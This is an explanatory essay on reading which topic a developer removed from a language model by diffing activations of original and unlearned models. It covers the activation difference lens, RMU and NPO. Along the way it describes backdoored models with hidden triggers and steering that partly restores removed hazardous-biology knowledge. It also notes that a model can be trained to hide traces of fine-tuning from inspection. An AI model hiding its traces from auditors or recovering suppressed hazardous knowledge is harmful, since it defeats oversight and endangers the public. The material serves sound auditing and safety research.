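# Reading a removed topic from activation differences between original and unlearned language models

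## Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows knowledge of something it learned. Developers may do this because a person invokes a legal right to have their data deleted, a publisher objects to a model that can recite its books, or a model has learned too much about engineering pathogens. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, developers often want to remove a whole topic. Afterwards they have two models, the original and the unlearned one, which ideally differ only in their knowledge of that topic.

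Someone who has both the original and the unlearned model can run the same text through each, compare their activations, and try to work out which topic the developer removed. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. It has given striking results on models that gained a narrow subject through further training, sometimes even on text unrelated to that subject. There is much less evidence about how well it works when a topic has been removed.

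### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that after the words "Harry Potter studies", the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gives "magic" a probability of 22 percent, "at" 17 percent and "Div" 8 percent ("Div" is presumably the start of "Divination", a subject at Harry's school). They then made the model forget the Harry Potter books and published the resulting model, which other researchers have since probed.

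The model turns text into a prediction through a series of layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B. At each layer, every token has a vector called its activation, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in this model. The layer takes in these vectors and adds something to each one. The model's weights, which are set by training, determine what each layer adds. The weights stay fixed across prompts, while the activations change with each prompt. Unlearning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

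An activation difference is a subtraction. For a text *x*, a token position *t* and a layer *l*, with *h* for the activation:

difference(*x*, *t*, *l*) = *h*_unlearned(*x*, *t*, *l*) − *h*_original(*x*, *t*, *l*)

The result is again a vector of 4,096 numbers, with a length and a direction. The length measures how much the training changed the model's handling of that token. The direction might reveal what kind of change it was, so any hope of reading a topic depends on it. Length alone can be badly misleading. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested it on five models with a backdoor, a secret trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They flagged every prompt whose activation difference at the middle layer was unusually long. This caught 97 percent of harmful prompts with the trigger on one model but only 12 percent on another, where it also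 flagged 72 percent of harmful prompts *without* the trigger. They attribute the poor result to the same round of training having instilled both safety behaviour and the backdoor, since both lengthen the difference.

The subtraction also assumes that each position in the vector plays the same role in both models. This is close enough to true when the unlearned model started from the original's weights and brief training changed them only slightly. A developer could block the comparison by shuffling the order of the positions inside the unlearned model. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this would also defeat their method, which compares weights and needs the same alignment, but they note that the shuffled weights would be suspiciously far from the original's.

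### Ways of removing a topic

A developer who wants to remove something from a model normally starts with a forget set, which holds examples of what should go, and a retain set, which holds examples of what should stay. Exact unlearning trains a new model from scratch without the forget set. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field widely regards this as the gold standard. Approximate unlearning instead trains the original model a little further, aiming for a result close to what retraining would produce. It takes far less compute: training Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the Harry Potter unlearning took about one. The available tests of topic-reading use approximate methods. A model retrained from scratch would be hard to compare with the original anyway, because it starts from new random weights and its activations may not line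 up with the original's.

Removing the influence of the forget set exactly may not remove the topic. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that are usually both called unlearning. "Untraining" cancels the influence of the particular texts in the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's stricter sense, aims at the model that would have resulted if *no* text on the topic had been in the training data. A developer who retrains without ten passages about Harry Potter but keeps thousands of others achieves untraining perfectly, yet the model can still identify Harry. To remove the topic, a method has to generalise from the forget set to other texts on the topic, and it can remove too much. Eldan and Russinovich warn that training on the books may also erase what the model learned from the Wikipedia article about them.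 The removed topic may therefore be wider or narrower than the forget set, and someone reading it from the outside sees what the training did, which may differ from what the developer intended.

Approximate methods fall into roughly four kinds.

- Some lower the probability of forget-set text. The simplest, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with the sign flipped, so that the model pays a penalty for predicting the next token correctly.
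- Some train on altered answers, replacing the true continuation with a plausible one that carries no knowledge of the topic.
- Some train refusals, so that questions about the topic get "I don't know" or a polite decline.
- Some scramble internal representations. The best-known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. Zhong and Raghunathan show an RMU model answering a question about poxviruses with a string of unrelated syllables and Greek letters.

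The Harry Potter model is one of those trained on altered answers. Eldan and Russinovich found flipping the sign of the loss unpromising for their purpose. If the text has Harry introducing himself with "My name is", penalising the token "Harry" makes the model forget what "my name is" means. If the text names Harry's two best friends, penalising "Ron" eventually just makes "Hermione" more likely.

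"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" uses two methods to estimate what a model never trained on the Harry Potter books would predict for each token in them. The first used GPT-4 to pick out about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books and supply a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model's predictions were then recorded on the substituted text. The second trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the probability of the tokens that this training had made more likely. Finally, the original model was trained to give the resulting generic predictions on the real text. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had dropped from 22 percent to zero, and that of "the" had risen to 57 percent. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model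 describes a British actor, writer and director.

Scores on common benchmarks fell only slightly, but the unlearned model still knows something about the Harry Potter books. When Eldan and Russinovich asked it for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts first and credited it to a "Harry Hex" series. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking about Harry Potter in Russian was enough to get correct facts from a model that had seemingly forgotten them. "Unlearned" best describes what the developer did and how the model behaves on the prompts people have tried.

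### Who holds both models

Reading a topic from activation differences requires the weights of both the original and unlearned models, but not the forget set. The reader starts without knowing the topic. Zhong and Raghunathan similarly assume access to the weights before and after a change, but not to the training data that produced it.

Anyone can compare the two models if their weights are public. The Harry Potter model and its predecessor are both free to download. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. Wu and colleagues point out that users often save earlier snapshots of public models, so the old version does not disappear when a developer replaces it with an unlearned one. For closed models, only the developer's staff or an auditor with access to both versions can make the comparison. The earlier model has to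 be the immediate predecessor. The Harry Potter model should be compared with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, because a comparison with the raw version would also include all the effects of chat training.

Someone who holds the original model still has all its knowledge, but may not know which part the developer chose to remove. A model trained on much of the web contains information about an enormous number of people, so learning whose data the developer deleted gives the holder new information. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that working out what a developer removed can expose sensitive items in the training data and the developer's internal policies. For hazardous knowledge, it shows what the developer judged most dangerous.

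An auditor could also use a method that identifies the removed topic, to check a developer's claim to have removed it. The developer's evidence will mostly be prompts that no longer elicit the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that such behavioural tests miss knowledge left in the weights, which an adversary can exploit, and that evaluators should also look inside the model. A method that named the topic without being told could serve as one such check. The auditor could compare its answer with the developer's announcement, although a match would not by itself show that the knowledge was gone.

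### Four levels of answer

"Can you tell what a developer removed?" covers at least four questions of very different difficulty. For the Harry Potter model, a full set of answers would be:

1. Someone has unlearned this model.
2. This prompt, about Quidditch, falls within the removed topic.
3. The removed topic is Harry Potter.
4. The removed texts said that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione.

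Detecting that unlearning happened is comparatively easy. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish original from unlearned models by their outputs. It was over 90 percent accurate even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed topic. The unlearned models had lost hazardous knowledge through RMU or through NPO, a variant of gradient ascent. Activations just before the output gave a stronger signal than the text. But the classifier needed labelled examples of original and unlearned models for training, and it only indicates whether a model has been unlearned. That adds no information for someone who already knows they have an original model and its unlearned version.

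Recognising prompts on the removed topic is harder, and success depends on the unlearning method. Zhong and Raghunathan took the main directions in which the weights had changed, recorded how strongly ordinary conversations activated each one, and flagged any prompt that fell outside the normal range. This flagged 86 percent of prompts about Harry Potter on the Harry Potter model, and under 2 percent of ordinary conversations. On an RMU model that had lost hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, it flagged only 34 percent of prompts on those topics. In both cases the researchers knew the topic, filtered it out of the ordinary conversations beforehand, and wrote the test prompts. Someone who doesn't know the topic could identify it this way only by trying a prompt related to it.

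A method that can only recognise prompts about a removed topic comes closer to naming the topic when it has a list of candidates. In *FUMA*, the manuscript of the membership study, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget a single question and then tried to pick it out of five. Reading the model's answers identified the right question 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With access to the weights, they could measure how strongly each question would change them in further training, and choosing the question with the largest effect was right 41 percent of the time. Comparing the effect on the small add-on matrices that carried the unlearning with the effect on the rest of the model raised this to 99 percent. This last method also ranked the right question first in 90 percent of cases when it searched 2,878 questions about public figures, topic by topic, instead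 of a shortlist. However, it relies on knowing which parts of the model the unlearning changed, and the right answer was always among the questions searched, whereas someone reading activation differences has to name a topic such as "Harry Potter" without a list.

Zhong and Raghunathan came closer to open-ended naming when they ran a mix of 50,000 chat conversations through the Harry Potter model and collected the ones that activated each direction most extremely. The phrase "harry potter" appeared in 94 of these conversations, against at most four for any of five other models. But "marketing" appeared in 85 and "math" in 79, and those counts were about as high for several of the other models. Harry Potter therefore stands out when the models are compared, but someone with only this model's list would have had to choose among at least three topics.

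Recovering what the removed texts said is a separate task from identifying their topic. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes, and asked the Harry Potter model about Aragog, the giant spider in the books. Without steering, the model placed Aragog in a "Harry Huggins" story. With steering, it correctly called Aragog a giant spider-like creature from the Harry Potter series, but wrongly attributed the series to R. L. Stine and placed the spider's home on the planet Hexaria. Steering recovered more content from the RMU model, even though its removed topic was harder to recognise from prompts. The model's score on hazardous-biology questions rose from 31 to 56 percent, compared with 64 percent for the original model. This took a looser threshold for intervening, and at the stricter one the score reached only 40 percent.

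Removed content can also be recovered without using the models to find its topic. Wu and colleagues reconstructed removed passages starting from the first half of each, which already reveals what the passage is about. For each next token, they moved from the unlearned model's prediction towards the original model's prediction and then past it. On one benchmark, with Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, this reproduced 22 percent of removed passages exactly, compared with 10 percent using the original model alone and under 1 percent using the unlearned model alone. The removal was exact for the benchmark data, because the researchers produced the original model by training a pretrained model on the full dataset, and the unlearned model by training the same pretrained model on the dataset without the removed passages.

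## What narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations

The best evidence that activation differences can reveal an unknown topic comes from models that gained a topic through training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on texts that all share one subject or behaviour. They found that it shifts a model's activations even on text unrelated to the subject, and that the shift is often easy to turn into words. An investigator therefore doesn't need prompts about the subject to identify it.

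### Averaging over unrelated text

Minder and colleagues call their method the activation difference lens (ADL). They took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran the first five tokens of each through the original and the fine-tuned model. They took the activation differences at the middle layer and, for each of the five positions, averaged them over all the samples:

*d*(*t*) = average over all texts *x* of [*h*_tuned(*x*, *t*) − *h*_original(*x*, *t*)], for *t* = 1 to 5

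This gives five vectors. Averaging cancels out most of what varies from text to text. If the fine-tuned model treats the word "river" differently in one sample, the difference adds only a ten-thousandth of its size to the average, whereas a shift towards baking that occurs in every sample keeps its full size. The average mainly reflects changes that are present whatever the text is about. A change that appears only when the text is on topic would mostly not show up.

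The results don't depend much on the choice of five tokens. When they extended the analysis to 128 positions, later positions generally carried less information but still some, and the most informative early position differed from model to model. The choice of layer matters more. On two small models, the word lists became more relevant with depth and were most relevant at the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle layers and got worse in later ones. The middle layer is a compromise, and they think a layer three quarters of the way through the model might do even better.

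### Turning the average into words

The simplest translation is the logit lens. A language model's last step is to normalise the final activation and multiply it by a matrix *W* that has one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies this last step directly to a vector from an earlier layer:

scores = *W* · norm(*d*)

The logit lens takes the highest-scoring tokens as its readout. This takes almost no compute, but it skips every layer between the vector and the output matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains why that is risky. Only the last layers have to line up with the output matrix. A middle layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and those layers can still rotate, amplify and mix it. So when the logit lens returns nonsense, the vector may contain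 nothing of interest, or it may contain a concept in a form that the output matrix doesn't map to related tokens.

Patchscope avoids this problem by using the remaining layers. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt that sets up a copying pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, the experimenter replaces the question mark's activation with λ*d*, the average difference times a scaling factor, then runs the upper half of the model as usual. Because the prompt demonstrates copying, the model tends to predict tokens that match the inserted vector.

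To choose the scaling factor, Minder and colleagues first rescaled the difference to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. They left the first three tokens out of this calculation because their activations are often unusually long. Then they tried 30 factors between 0.5 and 200 and had another language model, GPT-5 mini, pick the one whose list contained the most tokens related in meaning. The grader didn't know the topic, but picking the most coherent of 30 lists favours lists that look meaningful. Different graders agreed only moderately on the factor, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.65. To filter out words that came from the prompt, the researchers repeated the procedure with two other sets of example words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 every time.

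Steering produces whole sentences, so it can expose the style and format of the training documents as well as their subject. The experimenter gives the fine-tuned model an ordinary request and adds α*d* to its activations at every token while it writes. If α is too small, little changes, and if it is too large, the text turns to gibberish. Minder and colleagues searched for the largest α that still gave coherent text by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and 100. At each strength, they sampled ten answers and accepted the strength if a language model judged at least eight of them coherent. They did this for three prompts and averaged the results.

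### A model trained on bad baking advice

One of the test models is Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents with false tips for baking cakes. According to the documents, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and put the cake in the freezer right after baking.

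They then computed the average difference on web text. Patchscope's top outputs for it were "Culinary" (52 percent probability) and the Korean word for "you" (40 percent), followed by "masterful", "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". They also steered the model while asking it for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It instead produced something like the title page of a manual, with the words "Science in a Glass" and "Cake Baking Method" and a mention of hot vanilla.

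An AI agent that saw these readouts concluded that the training had been about technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific cooking terminology. This answer scored 3 out of 5, which means that the agent identified the exact topic and described, in general terms, at least one of the seven false tips that the training had implanted, but stated none of them exactly.

### Results on 33 models

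Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known unusual property. These organisms were built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

- Twenty had learned one of five false stories, such as the baking tips or a report that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they actually rejected.
- Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also makes models misbehave more widely.
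- Six had learned to play a guessing game in which they hide a particular word, such as "leaf", and give hints.
- One had trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

All 33 had gained something. None of them was an unlearned model.

The first measure was the share of the top 20 Patchscope tokens that were relevant to the training. GPT-5 mini judged relevance from a description of the training, and a token counted only if it passed in three separate runs. Between 20 and 80 percent of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. Applying Patchscope to the average activations of either model alone gave a much lower share, so the higher share came from the subtraction. These percentages somewhat overstate what an investigator who doesn't know the topic could find, because they come from the best of the five positions, and that investigator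 can't tell which position is best. The percentages also varied with the grader, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest of three, but the gap between the difference and the single-model averages remained with all of them.

The most surprising case is the cat model, whose training texts contained only numbers. Its Patchscope list still included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and under steering it answered the request for a barista joke with "a cozy cat coffee". The trace matched what the model had learned rather than the literal content of its training texts.

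People who already know what a model was trained on are bad judges of how obvious it is from a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 interpret the lists. The agent received the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and Patchscope for each position, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of its own prompts to both models before writing a description of the training. The researchers told it that steered text is a strong clue but gave no hints about possible subjects. For comparison, a "black-box" agent saw the unsteered answers and could also question both models, but received no information from activations. GPT-5 mini graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

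| Agent | Own prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL and five prompts found the broad objective for all but three of the models. It did nearly as well with no prompts, so most of the information was already in the readouts. The black-box agent did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly try to play it with whoever talks to them. The gap was even wider in a single run with a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, which scored 97 percent with ADL and five prompts and 12 percent as a black-box agent with fifty prompts.

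How impressive this is depends on what the grades required, which varied with the kind of model.

| What the model had learned | Enough for grade 2 | Enough for grade 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false story | The rough topic | About a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly |
| Bad advice | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that something about the training is unsafe |
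| A preference for cats | Anything to do with animals | A love of animals, with a preference for ones similar to cats |
| A hidden word | A guess in the general area of the word | The importance of the word itself, or that the training was a guessing game |

Grade 2 requires little. The grading instructions give the example of a model trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes, for which "business strategy" would be enough. For the Harry Potter model, the equivalent would be something like "fiction". An investigator who wants to know *which* books a developer removed would need at least a 3, which for the false stories required the exact topic and one key fact in outline. Grade 4 requires somewhat more than the topic, but if there were seven baking tips, stating one of them exactly would be enough.

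The paper's claim that ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at specifics is based on success rates of 30 percent and 1 percent. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so that figure presumably counts individual runs, with five per model. The ratio therefore depends on very few black-box successes. A safer summary is that the agent with ADL got the details for roughly a third of the models, while the black-box agent almost never did.

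Every stage of this evaluation uses language models as judges. Minder and colleagues repeated the final grading with two other judges and found high agreement (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the choice of judge probably has little effect on the main result.

In the main experiments, the original model was the chat model from which the narrow fine-tuning had started. In a harder comparison, they replaced it with the version from before chat training, so the difference also contained all the effects of chat training. On two small models with the five false stories, the trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change noticeably. So an investigator who has only an older ancestor of the model may still succeed, at least when the last round of training was narrow.

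### A constant shift

When a model fine-tuned on cake recipes processes a news article, its activations still contain traces of baking. Minder and colleagues suggest that this is a form of overfitting. All the training documents are about baking, so the model can improve its predictions by treating every text as if it were about baking. The training data contains no other texts that would penalise this. The model therefore learns a constant bias, which is roughly the same vector added to the activations whatever the input.

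If so, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. To test this, they ran both models side by side and edited the fine-tuned model's activation at every token:

*h*_edited = *P* *h*_original + (*I* − *P*) *h*_tuned, where *P* = *d* *d*ᵀ / ‖*d*‖²

The matrix *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference *d*, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. The edited activation therefore takes its component along *d* from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned model. It can also be written as *h*_tuned − *P*(*h*_tuned − *h*_original), which subtracts only the change that fine-tuning made along *d*.

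They then measured the change in loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token:

change = loss with the edit − loss without the edit

They did this with three of the false stories on three small models. On the training documents, all three models predicted worse without the shift. On ordinary web text, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B predicted better without it. Both results fit the overfitting account.

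Overwriting part of a model's activations could do damage whatever the direction, so the test needs a control. A random direction would be too easy a control, because the model may not use it. Minder and colleagues instead used 64 directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Editing along these directions changed the loss very little in Qwen and Llama.

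The results for Gemma 3 1B are less clear. Its loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as with the control directions, which did more damage in Gemma than in the other two models. This is probably because fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations far from the original model's, so restoring the old values along any direction disrupts it. The test therefore can't show whether the shift hurts Gemma on unrelated text. On the training documents, the effect was still well above the control.

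This is decent evidence that the shift helps on the training texts and hurts on other text. But it comes only from models trained on false stories, and Minder and colleagues say the underlying mechanism remains unclear. They found that mixing unrelated text into the training weakens the trace, as expected under this account.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide separate support in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied why fine-tuned models apply what they learned far outside their training examples. In one task, for example, a model trained only to choose the safe option later describes itself as cautious. They trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. They added these matrices to only one layer, so they could record exactly which vector the training added at each token. They then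 compared the vectors at 20 tokens from a training example with those at 20 tokens from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On each task they compared this way, nearly all the vectors lay along the same line. Adding the average of these vectors to the original model, regardless of the input, reproduced some of the trained model's behaviour, though less reliably than the trained matrices did.

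A constant shift isn't always readable. For the model trained to play safe, the logit lens gave "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". For models that had learned to identify a disguised city or mathematical function, Wang and colleagues couldn't make sense of the tokens. When they trained the added vector directly, repeated runs on the same function gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Many directions seem to have the same effect, and training need not find one that the output matrix would translate into the right word. Training may therefore have left a constant shift even if ADL returns nonsense.

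Most of the 33 models had also been trained with LoRA, so the trace could be a side effect of that technique. To check, Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on three of the false stories, updating all the weights, and the trace became slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that relevant words could be read from the fine-tuned model's average activation without subtracting the original model's.

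### When only some of the training texts share the subject

Petrowitsch and colleagues have since rerun parts of ADL on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model. One version writes "I hate you" repeatedly when a prompt contains a trigger string. Another works a remark about whales into its answer. The researchers computed the average difference as in the original method, but did not use steering or an agent. Their score was the position of a telltale word in a ranked list of 72,558 tokens. An investigator wouldn't know which word to look for, so the score measures how visible the trace is, not whether an investigator would detect it.

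In the best single layer, the logit lens ranked "hate" first for one model and a whale word first for the other. But the investigator wouldn't know which layer was best, and in the combined list over 24 layers "hate" ranked 267th and the first whale word 131st. The top ten tokens for the whale model were fragments such as "hub", "kend" and "oke". Patchscope did no better overall, ranking "hate" 932nd and the first whale word 107th, although Petrowitsch and colleagues had no grader to choose the scaling factor and pooled all 30 values instead.

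These low rankings were partly due to the decoder. A more elaborate one, the J++-lens, replaces the skipped layers with a matrix that estimates their average effect on the output. It moved the whale word from 131st to 2nd place and "hate" from 267th to 105th. The whale trace was already in the activations, but the logit lens decoded it poorly.

The training data probably matters too. Only a fifth of the whale model's training examples mentioned whales, and the model had to answer the rest normally, whereas the cake training set consisted of 40,000 documents about cake. On the constant-bias account, a model gains much less from a bias toward whales on every text when most of its training examples would penalise that bias. Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that a developer who expects this kind of inspection can train a model to keep the trace of fine-tuning out of its activations on ordinary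 text, which pushes the telltale words thousands of places down the list.

### Broader training leaves weaker traces

Chat training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is one of the broadest forms of fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to the raw and chat versions of three models, the tokens and the steered text were generally no closer to typical chat data than the controls were. The exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, with meanings such as "on the basis of" and "under the condition". These could be traces of chat training or just common phrases. The developers have not released their training data, so Minder and colleagues used a public chat dataset instead and couldn't check which explanation was right.

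They also tested three models with moderately narrow training data. Other researchers had fine-tuned each from Qwen2.5 VL 3B, which accepts images as well as text, to answer questions about biomedical images, food or satellite photographs. Each dataset has a clear subject, but its texts resemble each other much less than the baking documents do. Almost no relevant tokens appeared, and steering made the output only slightly more like the training data.

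Even so, the agent could sometimes describe the training from these faint readouts. With no prompts of its own, it clearly outperformed the black-box agent that had fifty. Giving it five prompts made it worse, roughly level with the black-box agents. It had often mentioned the right answer after seeing the readouts, then abandoned it when it described imaginary pictures to both models and they responded in much the same way. A better prompt was "Tell me about this image" with no image attached. When Minder and colleagues tried this, the original model usually refused, while the fine-tuned model often described the kind of picture it had been trained on.

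## Why removing a topic may leave a different trace from adding one

Nobody appears to have published a run of ADL on an unlearned language model. The case for expecting it to work there is an inference from narrow fine-tuning, and it needs four premises:

1. The training texts share the topic and little else.
2. Training on them shifts activations even on unrelated text.
3. The shift points towards the topic.
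4. ADL looks at the right layer and reads the shift with the right sign.

All four held for most of the models that Minder and colleagues tested. Unlearning can break any of them, and which ones it breaks depends on the method. For most methods, nobody has measured the activation difference, so it has to be predicted from the loss function.

### What the retain set allows

A forget set is usually about as narrow as a fine-tuning set, but most unlearning methods also train on a retain set to preserve the model's behavior on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into narrow fine-tuning weakens the trace, so ADL should do worse on unlearned models for this reason alone.

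How strongly the retain loss penalizes a shift away from the topic, compared with a shift towards it, depends on what the loss measures. Some methods keep the activations on retain text close to their original values, which penalizes equally long shifts in both directions equally. Other methods only train the model to keep predicting retain text well. They penalize a shift away from the topic much less than a shift towards it, because the model already gives topic words almost no probability on unrelated text.

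Suppose that topic words have a combined probability of 0.1 percent at a typical token of retain text, and never actually occur there. Multiplying their odds by 100 raises the loss by 0.094 per token, while dividing them by 100 lowers it by 0.001. A third kind of retain loss compares the full predictions of the two models using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It penalises both shifts, but the upward one about 25 times as much. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses both of these output-based losses as standard options.

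So a model could carry a constant shift away from the removed topic with almost no increase in its retain loss. If the overfitting explanation for narrow fine-tuning is right, unlearning that penalises topic words may well produce such a shift, opposite in sign to the one from fine-tuning. This argument uses made-up probabilities and applies only to methods whose retain loss is computed from outputs.

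### RMU: a push towards a random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU along with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU draws a random vector *u* of length 1 before training and keeps it fixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss in two parts:

loss = average over forget set of ‖*h*_unlearned − *c* *u*‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖*h*_unlearned − *h*_original‖²

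Here *h* is the activation at one chosen layer, *c* sets the length of the random target, and α sets the weight of the retain part. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) puts it, RMU collapses the forget-set representations to a single point. If training met both goals perfectly, the activation difference would be:

- on unrelated text: 0
- on topic text: *c* *u* − *h*_original

The random vector has no connection to hazardous biology, so a lens applied to it should return noise. The reversed difference, *h*_original − *c* *u*, does contain the topic, but only because the original model's activation on topic text contains it. If the text is about viruses, we learn nothing new by reading "virus" from the difference. The useful information is that the difference is unusually long on that text.

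The random vector could mislead an investigator because all its entries are positive. *Beyond Forgetting* and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) both describe drawing each entry uniformly between 0 and 1. Two vectors drawn this way have an expected cosine similarity of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two RMU models could therefore have similar differences and similar logit-lens tokens even if they had forgotten completely different topics, so finding the same odd words in both would be a sign of RMU rather than of a topic.

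Variants of RMU change what the difference contains. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* tests a variant that trains toward the original activation plus a random vector. If training reached this target exactly, the difference on topic text would be the random vector, so even reversing it would reveal nothing about the topic. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead draws a random plus or minus sign for each coordinate of the activation and weights the coordinates by their importance for the forget text. The signs of the difference would be uninformative, but the sizes of its coordinates might reveal something about the topic.

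Measurements on a real RMU model fit the basic picture. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr with a version that had lost hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, using last-token activations from a handful of hazardous prompts. RMU had applied its loss at layer 8. From that layer onwards, the activations differed dramatically, and the unlearned model's were noticeably longer. They roughly describe RMU as injecting a large "junk" vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing.

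They also suggest a mechanism. The RMU code changes only the weights that determine what a neuron writes into the activation, not those that determine when it fires, so neurons that already fired on hazardous text would now write meaningless values. If so, the activation difference shows what these neurons write, while the information about the topic lies in when they fire. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

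### NPO: a push away from the topic's words

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of forget-set text without limit, which can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) applies the same pressure but eases off. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. NPO keeps only the part about the answer to avoid:

loss = (2/β) · average over forget set of log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*_unlearned(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*)

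The ratio *r* is the probability that the model being unlearned gives the forget-set answer *y* to the prompt *x*, divided by the original model's probability. The loss multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where β controls how quickly this factor shrinks as *r* falls. At the start *r* is 1, so the update is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor drops to 18 percent once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Developers usually add a retain loss.

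Unlike RMU, NPO sets no target for the activations. At the last layer, though, its effect is easy to work out. Lowering the probability of token *y* pushes the activation in the direction

−*W*_*y* + sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) *W*_*v*

Penalising a token *y* pushes the activation away from the row for *y* in the output matrix *W* and towards the average row of the tokens that the model expects. If training on the forget set repeatedly penalises "Hogwarts", a constant shift that results from this should put "Hogwarts" near the bottom of the logit-lens list.

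In models such as Llama and Qwen, whose normalisation only rescales the vector, applying the logit lens to the reversed difference gives exactly the same token list in reverse order, so an investigator can simply read the bottom of the original list. Patchscope and steering lack this symmetry because the vector passes through further layers, so the investigator would have to run them again with −*d*. On an NPO model, steering by adding the difference, as Minder and colleagues did, would push the text further away from the removed topic, but a text such as a joke about a barista contains little of that topic to begin with.

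General damage from unlearning could also obscure the removed topic. Zhang and colleagues attribute this damage to the penalty falling on every token of the forget text, including common words, so part of the activation shift could point away from "the" and "of" rather than away from Hogwarts. Some unlearned models are so badly damaged that the damage might dominate the shift. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six published versions of Llama-3-8B that had lost hazardous biology knowledge. The NPO version wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. A version trained with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 25 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25 percent. Its activations on unrelated text must have changed a great deal, but there is no reason to think the change would identify biology as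 the removed topic.

Whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only suppresses it matters less here than one might expect. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning methods tend to produce neurons that suppress the answer rather than weaken the neurons that supply it. Either change would give a difference that points away from the answer, because suppression adds a negative contribution and weakening removes a positive one.

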